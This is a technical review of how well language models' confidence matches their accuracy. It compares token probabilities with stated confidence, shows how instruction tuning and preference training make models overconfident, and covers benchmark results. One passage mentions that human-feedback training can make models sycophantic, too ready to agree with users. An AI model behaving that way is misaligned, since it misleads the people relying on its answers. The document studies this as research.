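Kim and Kang found 15 methods for obtaining the probability-based score in 12 earlier studies that compared the two kinds of confidence. The papers fully specified where they had obtained the score for 11 of the methods and linked code for seven. The table lists what a reader needs to know to interpret such a comparison. Its numbers come from Kim and Kang's 20 combinations unless it names another study.

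| What to report | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Which answer each score describes | Scoring the reference instead of the model's answer changed which score had the higher AUROC in 4 to 7 combinations |
| The full prompt before the scored answer, including the chat format | It moved the ECE difference by 0.287 and the AUROC difference by 0.189 |
| How the token probabilities were combined | Using only the first token moved the ECE difference by 0.05 to 0.06 |
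| The correctness rule | Exact match moved the ECE difference by 0.181 after the bare question, but by 0.005 after the original prompt |
| The method of estimating ECE | It moved the difference by at most 0.027 on average |
| Labelled examples available to each score | Tian and colleagues cut the ECE of ChatGPT's stated phrases on SciQ from 0.166 to 0.064 by fitting each phrase's value to data |
| The number of responses each score requires | Xiong and colleagues' agreement score used five responses, and their stated confidence one |

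Measuring token confidence by the probability a model gives the reference answer makes it look better than it is. That probability is high when the model is right, because its own answer often matches or resembles the reference, and low when the model is wrong, because the reference is then a different answer. The score therefore contains some information from the answer key, which a real system would not have.

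The correctness rule had such uneven effects on ECE because some scores were above accuracy and others were below it. Exact match lowered measured accuracy by 0.106. With the bare question, token confidence was mostly below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so this drop reduced the token score's error and increased the stated score's error. With the original prompt, both scores were above accuracy, and both errors grew by about the same amount.

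A comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence should report both ECE and AUROC, with an interval for the difference between the two scores on the same answers. It should also include a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, because the results of Ni and colleagues look much less impressive beside such a baseline. If the scores will guide decisions after recalibration, the recalibration should use the same labelled examples for both.

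A confidence score has to be recalibrated in the context where a system will use it. Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic correction to token confidence in one context and applied it to the same answers in another. Compared with a correction fitted in the right context, this raised the Brier score by 0.124 when they moved from the original prompt to the bare question, and by 0.149 in the other direction. Changing the prompt can also make a threshold for declining to answer fail, even if the model and questions stay the same.

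## What instruction tuning does to confidence

Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities large base models assigned to answer options were well calibrated. In most direct comparisons, the instruction-tuned version of a model answers more questions correctly than the base version but is also more overconfident.

### Why predicting text should give calibrated probabilities

There is a theoretical reason to expect base models to be well calibrated, but it depends on three premises, each of which later training can make false.

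| Premise | Why it matters | How later training can break it |
|---|---|---|
| The training penalty is a proper scoring rule | The average penalty is lowest when probabilities equal true frequencies | Training on human preferences rewards replies that people like, not accurate probabilities |
| The test resembles the training text | Calibration on the training text then carries over to the test | The model learns from a different kind of text, written as a conversation |
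| The answer is a single token | The token's probability is then the probability of the answer | The model learns to open with words such as "Sure" instead of the answer |

Suppose a model gives its chosen option letter a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average logarithmic penalty for dividing the probability between this letter and the rest is 0.696. Giving the letter 0.6 would lower the penalty to 0.673. In general, if the true frequency is $p$ and the model gives $q$, the avoidable part of the penalty is

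$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is zero only when $q = p$. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so it should remove simple errors of this kind. The model does not have to be good at a subject to be calibrated on it. If it has learned no chemistry, it can still be calibrated on four-option chemistry questions by giving each option 25%.

Image classifiers usually train on the same penalty, yet Guo and colleagues found that a large classifier was overconfident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the penalty on text the model has not seen, and stop before it rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, and often keep training while the penalty on new images rises.

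Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated base model will make mistakes, even if it is calibrated only by a weaker standard than ECE. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but its probabilities would match ordinary text poorly.

### From single tokens to meanings

Most answers are longer than one token and can be worded in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues studied calibration over meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model. Their confidence measure, a form of consistency confidence, is the share of responses in the largest group. The answer counts as correct if that group's meaning matches the reference answer.

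Pretraining makes no explicit use of meanings, so it is not obvious why this share should match accuracy. The researchers explain the match in three steps, some better supported than others.

They prove the first step. Take a model that is 70% confident but 60% accurate over meanings. One could correct it by making every wording of its favoured answer less likely:

$$\tilde p(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau} & \text{if response } z \text{ expresses the favoured answer} \\ p(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

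Setting $\tau = -0.44$ lowers a confidence of 70% to 60% and reduces the average penalty. By the theorem, a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this form, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, can lower its average penalty.

The second step is the assumption that, during pretraining, the model learns any correction that is easy for it to learn. This assumption has partial theoretical support.

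The third step is to show when these corrections are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make all the "Paris" answers less likely, it must adjust its first token according to how likely each opening is to end in "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this takes little extra computation if the model can already estimate which answer its response is likely to give. They therefore expect a base model to be calibrated over meanings when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it cannot predict which answer is right.

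They tested this in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), GSM8K and a set of mostly competition-level maths problems. Nearly all base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

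This calibration disappeared on the maths problems when models reasoned before answering. The theory predicts this, because a model usually cannot work out the result of a long calculation in advance. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the samples.

The researchers also measured how well models could predict their own answers. For base Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K problems. Where the add-on did this well, the model was also well calibrated. This test needs no answer key, so it could signal miscalibration on unlabelled questions.

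Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident in the same experiments. The most informative comparison used three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and one that had then also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because training on example responses uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule, and DPO does not use one.

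Under the theory, even base models can be poorly calibrated on some tests. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration problems on TruthfulQA because its questions target common misconceptions and so are not a fair sample of the training text. But Kadavath and colleagues' largest base model was well calibrated on TruthfulQA when it was shown lettered answer options, so a question's format may affect calibration as much as its subject does.

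### The first measurements before and after tuning

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. A temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the error on three different tests. With two options, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76.

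A single temperature worked on all three tests, which suggests that the training had mostly stretched the scale of the probabilities and left much of their information intact. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh likewise reported in 2025 that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted correctness. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature cannot correct.

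OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides the best-known measurement. On a subset of MMLU, the model's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after further training that included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two versions were about equally accurate on multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, so lower ability is unlikely to explain the higher ECE.

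The ECE of 0.074 understates how overconfident GPT-4 was in its chosen answers, because OpenAI calculated it over the probabilities of all four letters. If these add up to 1, any excess probability on the chosen letter leaves the other three too low by the same total. For example, if a model gives its chosen letter 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, that letter is 0.2 too high and the others are on average 0.067 too low. The ECE over all four is then 0.1, half the gap on the chosen letter. GPT-4's confidence in its chosen letter was therefore probably about 15 percentage points too high. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training caused the change.

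### Separating the training from the chat format

People normally prompt instruction-tuned models in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format itself might have caused the miscalibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the format from that of the tuning.

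One study used MMLU to test six open models that have both a base and a tuned version. It compared the option-letter probabilities of the base version, the tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the tuned version in its chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with plain prompt | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
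| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning alone raised the ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Both increases occurred in all six models. Tuning is therefore the main cause, and prompting a tuned model without the chat format removes only a small part of the increase. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points from tuning and 1.1 from the chat format, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy did.

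The size of the effect varied widely. Tuning worsened calibration more for the smaller model in each family than for the larger one, and it raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B by only 2 points. In the chat format, the ECE of Gemma 3 4B was almost equal to its error rate, so the model must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as covering all four letters, like OpenAI's, but the values fit scores computed on the chosen letter alone. Gemma 3 4B had a Brier score of 0.416 at 58% accuracy. A Brier score averaged over all four letters could not exceed 0.32 at that accuracy if the four probabilities add up to 1. GPT-4's estimated gap of 15 points on its chosen letter is therefore the better figure to compare with the table, and it is within the range of the open models.

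### Rating every option

The researchers then asked the models explicitly for their confidence. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and measured confidence in it as P(True), as a percentage from 0 to 100, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows ECE averaged over the six models. The last two rows differ in whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's.

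| Version of the model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, chat format, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Tuning made all three scores worse on average. Stated percentages had a higher ECE than P(True) for every model in every version. Tian and colleagues found that chat models are better calibrated when they state their confidence, but they tested only the answers the models gave, and compared stated confidence with the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. Here, three of every four rated answers are wrong, so a model that states a high number for nearly everything has a high ECE.

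Exactly one option is right, so a model's confidence ratings for the four options should sum to 100%. When the answers appeared in the model's turn, the average sum was between about 198% and 315%, depending on the score.

A scorer that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188 on this test. Only two of the twelve entries in the table have a better average Brier score: P(True) from base models, at 0.163, and phrases for answers in the user's turn, at 0.181. Most of these ratings were therefore less accurate as probabilities than a constant 25%, which uses no information about the question, although recalibration might still have made them useful.

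To get each stated percentage, the researchers computed the probability of every possible number, adjusted it for how likely that number was without the question, and chose the number with the highest adjusted probability. This adjustment counteracts a preference for short labels, but it also penalises a number that a model favours whatever the question, such as 95%. The stated percentages can therefore differ from what the models would have written.

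### Confidence in the model's own answers

Moving an answer from the user's turn to the model's own turn raised the model's confidence in it by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models. When confidence was expressed in phrases, Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident in answers in its own turn, while Llama 3.1 70B was less than 3 points more confident. Expected calibration error also rose in all 18 combinations of model and score, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant.

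The researchers put each of the four options in the model's turn, whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the effect comes from how the conversation presents the answer rather than from the model recognising its own work. When they asked for confidence as a percentage or a phrase, they also wrote "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the turn from that of the word "your".

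The direction of the effect is surprising because training with human feedback can also make models sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this as another way such training distorts confidence. If sycophancy were the stronger influence here, models would have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that tuned models treat an answer in their own turn as one they must have had reason to give.

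The same pattern appeared on other tests. On GSM8K, average ECE was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.142 for P(True) and 0.080 for percentages. The differences were 0.071 and 0.063 on TruthfulQA, and 0.063 and 0.148 on MMLU without options. GPT-5.2 also showed the bias on MMLU, where ECE differed by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for phrases.

Users can reduce overconfidence without retraining a model by pasting its answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. This resembles the self-probing prompt that Xiong and colleagues tested. On MMLU, the method closed about half of the gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between tuned and base models when confidence was measured by P(True), and most of the gap when models stated a percentage. When models expressed confidence in phrases, the method left tuned models with a lower ECE than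 base models.

These models are so overconfident that any general reduction in confidence would lower their ECE, but there is some sign that they also judged answers better when the answers appeared in the user's turn. They gave one group of wrong answers confidence close to 0 in the user's turn but as high as 60% in their own. Overall, however, they gave right and wrong answers similar ranges of confidence in both turns.

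### Rewards for sounding sure

One proposed cause is the reward model, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score replies during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence, whether or not the answer is right. A model trained to maximise these scores will learn to state high confidence.

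The table compares a Llama 3 8B model trained only on example responses with the same model after ordinary PPO and after a version of PPO that corrects the reward for this bias. The results are for stated confidence when the model answered without reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, before PPO | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, before PPO | ECE, PPO | ECE, corrected PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.2% | 11.0% | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
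| SciQ | 87.3% | 91.1% | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.8% | 76.4% | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.046 |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on two of the three tests, but accuracy rose on those tests, so the lower ECE does not show that confidence fell. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On SciQ, that sum was 0.966 before PPO and 0.979 after it. The same calculation shows a rise of 0.010 to 0.015 on all three tests, and also on all three when the model reasoned first. PPO therefore raised confidence, as the explanation predicts, but only slightly. The model was already extremely confident before PPO, and reward bias cannot be the source of that earlier overconfidence.

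The corrected reward lowered the ECE on every test in the table, so the reward clearly affects the confidence a model states. This is weaker evidence about where overconfidence comes from, because a reward that discourages high stated confidence would lower it whatever the original cause. The ranking of answers by confidence changed little. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.589 before PPO, 0.582 after ordinary PPO and 0.584 after the corrected version.

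### Probability concentrated on one answer

A second explanation applies more directly to token probabilities. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute miscalibration to preference collapse, in which preference training concentrates a model's probability on the favoured answer and leaves little for alternatives that might be right.

The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how this can happen. Training with human feedback usually balances a higher reward against staying close to the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting probability of reply $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight on staying close, the best possible balance is

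$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model starts with well-calibrated probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two answers. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, its probability rises to 0.92. The reward depends on which answer people prefer, and nothing in the formula keeps the probability equal to how often the answer is correct.

The formula may also explain why a single temperature corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' models. If rewards rise in proportion to the logarithm of the starting probability, training raises the starting probabilities to a power and renormalises them. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature reverses it exactly. If rewards follow some other pattern, no single temperature will reverse the change. Xiao and colleagues likewise distinguish a calibratable regime, in which ECE can reach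 zero, from a non-calibratable one.

The results for the three versions of Mistral support this second explanation. DPO learns from preferences without a separate reward model, so a reward model's bias toward confident wording cannot have caused the DPO version's miscalibration, although the preference data might contain a similar bias. The MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also fit this explanation better, because an option letter contains no confident wording to reward. Both causes can operate together, with reward bias mainly affecting stated confidence and concentration mainly affecting token probabilities.

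Training on example responses may also worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. A logarithmic penalty encourages calibration only on the training text, and a set of uniformly confident example answers differs from test questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add benchmark scoring as a cause outside the training algorithm. Most benchmarks give zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so developers who aim for high scores end up rewarding guesses. This explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains less well why their stated confidence is too high, because a model could guess and still report a confidence of 30%.

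### Tests in which tuning helped

Tuning does not always make calibration worse. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models, including eight pairs of base and tuned models, on sorting voice-assistant requests into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. The prompt listed the types and told the model to reply with the label only. They measured confidence as the sequence probability of the model's reply.

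| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.6% | 58.0% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.4% | 43.8% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
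| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three. It cut the ECE by more than half for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The smallest difference, for Llama-3.2-1B, could be due to chance, since there were only 500 requests.

Several of the base models were badly calibrated, unlike those in the MMLU comparison. The base Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.396, above its error rate of 0.31, so it must have been underconfident on many requests. Poor calibration is expected when the premises of the theoretical argument fail. Here, the prompt contained no solved examples, and the labels were often longer than one token. A base model also has had no training to reply with a label alone, so it may spread its probability over other continuations.

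If a base model is underconfident, raising its confidence through tuning can improve its calibration. The same change would make a calibrated model overconfident, as happened on MMLU. This would reconcile some of the results, but not all, because Ganesh and colleagues do not report whether each model was overconfident or underconfident. They also warn that their score depends on the length of the label. Pythia-1.4B had the lowest ECE of all 41 models, 0.032, with an accuracy of 3%.

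*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found a similarly mixed pattern in models that answer questions about images. It compared versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL before and after fine-tuning on several sets of questions. Calibration worsened on some sets but more often improved.

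## How confidence errors vary with ability, difficulty and reasoning

More accurate models are usually better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, but they are not always better calibrated. The same model can look calibrated on easy questions and very overconfident on hard ones.

### Accuracy and confidence in 14 chat models

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) compared 14 chat models on five multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag, MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out who or what a sentence refers to. The researchers prompted the models to reply with only a letter and measured confidence as the maximum softmax probability at that letter.

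Most of the models were clearly overconfident. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but only weakly with ECE (−0.21, which could easily be due to chance). If all the models had been equally confident, the more accurate ones would have had lower ECEs. The weak correlation therefore suggests that the more accurate models were also more confident, so the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same.

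Fourteen models are too few to show that accuracy and calibration are unrelated. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for their correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36. The interval for the correlation between accuracy and ranking runs from about 0.53 to 0.94, so only that link is well established here.

Plaut and colleagues also let each model decline to answer when its confidence was below a threshold, which they chose for that model using 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and declining earned 0. The table gives the points per 100 questions for six of the models.

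| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Points, always answering | Points, with declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but declining to answer some questions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 25 points and SOLAR's by only 8, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Falcon's large gain means little, since a model can raise a negative score to 0 by declining every question.

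Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC comes from lucky guesses. Consider a perfectly calibrated model that answers some four-option questions correctly with full confidence and guesses at random on the rest. Its AUROC would be about 0.59 at 29% accuracy and 0.98 at 87%. A rise in AUROC with accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model has become better at detecting its own mistakes.

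Lucky guesses may also explain why confidence was worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on WinoGrande. The average AUROC there was 0.579, compared with 0.678 on HellaSwag, although average accuracy was about the same (59% and 58%). WinoGrande's questions have two options and HellaSwag's have four, so guesses succeed more often on WinoGrande. At these accuracies, a model that either knows the answer or guesses would have an AUROC of about 0.66 with two options and 0.88 with four. Plaut and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models.

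### Stated confidence in 15 newer models

In a 2026 test of stated confidence, more accurate models did tend to be better calibrated. For this test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a wrong option
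- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

Fifteen model versions answered every question three times, each time stating a probability that the answer was correct. One human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the Brier score that each would have had by always stating its average accuracy as its probability.

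| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
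| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.79 across all 15 models, and still −0.71 without Flash-Lite, the worst model. The earlier study used a different type of score, different questions and older models, and any of these may explain the contrast in results.

Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This baseline is unfair to models of middling accuracy. A model that is right 55% of the time and always states 55% is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than random guessing, but its Brier score is about 0.25. The last column of the table gives a fairer comparison, against a constant confidence. Flash-Lite's confidence was clearly worse than the constant, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Claude Sonnet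 4's were about as good.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated. On the Brier score, its difference from Claude Opus 4.6 disappears when rounded to three decimals and is much smaller than the variation between runs. The two models reached the same score in different ways, however. Gemini gave more right answers, while Claude's confidence improved more on a constant (by 0.079, against 0.040). The volunteer's confidence improved on a constant by even more, 0.103.

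The stronger models were underconfident on unknowable questions. They typically stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that. Perhaps some of the invented options were less plausible than the true one, so a model that treated the question as a pure guess would understate its chances.

The test is small and unusual. One person wrote all the questions, in English. One volunteer cannot represent people in general. A quarter of the questions are unanswerable by design, which favours models that tend to state 25% confidence. Several models refused to quote copyrighted books, and the researchers counted each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence.

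### Why hard questions bring out overconfidence

Most models lower their confidence on hard questions, but by much less than their accuracy falls. For example, a hypothetical model might state the same confidence for every question in a set, equal to 70% plus a quarter of its accuracy on that set.

| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
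| Medium | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| Hard | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

A researcher would call this model well calibrated after testing it only on the easy set, but extremely overconfident after testing it only on the hard set, even though its behaviour is the same.

The example also shows how mixing questions of different difficulty can raise a benchmark's measure of discrimination. Within each set, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Combining the three sets in equal numbers raises the AUROC to 0.84, because the model is more confident on easy questions. Confidence scores like these could help a system decide which questions to pass to a person, but they could not distinguish right from wrong answers to questions of equal difficulty.

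In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating the effect of difficulty. They wrote short factual questions in nine languages, some from Wikipedia articles that exist in many languages (such as which continent the Nile flows through) and some from articles that exist in only one (such as which mountain range the Arik Ridge belongs to). They used the same format, request for confidence and grading for both kinds of question.

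For 12 models, the average ECE was 0.13 on the general questions and 0.50 on the local ones. The average F-score, a measure close to accuracy, fell from about 75% to 22%. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence was roughly accuracy plus ECE, which means it fell by about 15 points, from 87% to 72%, while accuracy fell by more than 50.

Translating the questions into English lowered the average ECE to 0.06 on the general questions but only to 0.48 on the local ones. Translation did not make answers to the local questions more accurate, so the small improvement there must have come from somewhat better confidence estimates.

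English questions of this type give similar results. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked models for their best guess and their confidence as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, but the models' calibration still had a lot of room to improve. OpenAI's larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their "mini" versions. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) also found that all the models it tested on software development questions were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but their accuracy stayed well below their stated confidence.

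### Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 and 2026

The best-known examples of very large calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam. At its launch in January 2025, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. By August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam was GPT-5, with an accuracy of 25% and a calibration error of 50%. Of the 33 entries, 28 still had a calibration error of 70% or more.

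In late 2026, the ten most accurate models with a calibration figure on the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had calibration errors between 20% and 57%. The table compares some models from both periods. Its last column shows each model's error rate, which is roughly what its calibration error would be if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
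|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

Much of the improvement since 2025 comes from higher accuracy, which leaves less room for overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost twice as many questions right as GPT-5 but had about the same calibration error, close to what it would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence. The most accurate entry in late 2026 had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%, not far below the 45% it would have had by always stating 100%. The next most accurate had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost exactly as accurate as this second model, so equally accurate models can differ greatly in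 calibration.

This limit will soon make calibration error less informative. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence on every question and still have a calibration error of only about 20%.

Faulty questions made the models look worse than they were. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected many of the questions and answers and retested the models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% on the full set, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the corrected questions alone, its accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. In all four cases, accuracy and calibration error add up to 93–97%, as they would for a model that states about 95% confidence on nearly every question.

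The way Scale AI and its partners chose the questions also exaggerated overconfidence, at least for the models of that time. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The selection affects later models less, but it still matters if they share mistakes with the screening models.

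### Comparing models with trivia players

People often overestimate their knowledge too, so a comparison with them shows how unusual models' errors are. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) organised trivia matches among 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Each of the 243 questions has at least five sentences of clues to one answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. A team can interrupt, or "buzz", at any time to answer. It should buzz once it is confident enough, because waiting too long lets the other team answer first.

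The models buzzed with wrong answers more often than the human teams and with right answers less often. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain this, because for most of each question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than three quarters of the people to have the right answer. In a separate survey of 15 players, people who had the right answer buzzed more than half the time at most points in a question, while models did so less than 45% of the time.

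The comparison between people and models isn't entirely fair. People decided for themselves when to buzz, while the researchers set a threshold for each model's token confidence using older, easier questions. Some of the models' early buzzes may therefore reflect a threshold that did not suit the new questions. The question writers had also revised their clues until GPT-3.5 answered wrongly, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. All the people were experienced players, and the game trains players to judge what they know.

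Sung and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, CalScore. It multiplies the model's confidence by 1 if its answer is right and by −1 if it is wrong, and gives more weight to clues at which few people have answered correctly. Unlike the Brier score, it does not reward honest reports. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected value before weighting is

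$$c\,p - c\,(1-p) = c\,(2p-1)$$

At $p = 0.7$, this is highest when the model states 100%. A good CalScore therefore shows that a model states high confidence when it is likely to be right, which suits a quiz, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

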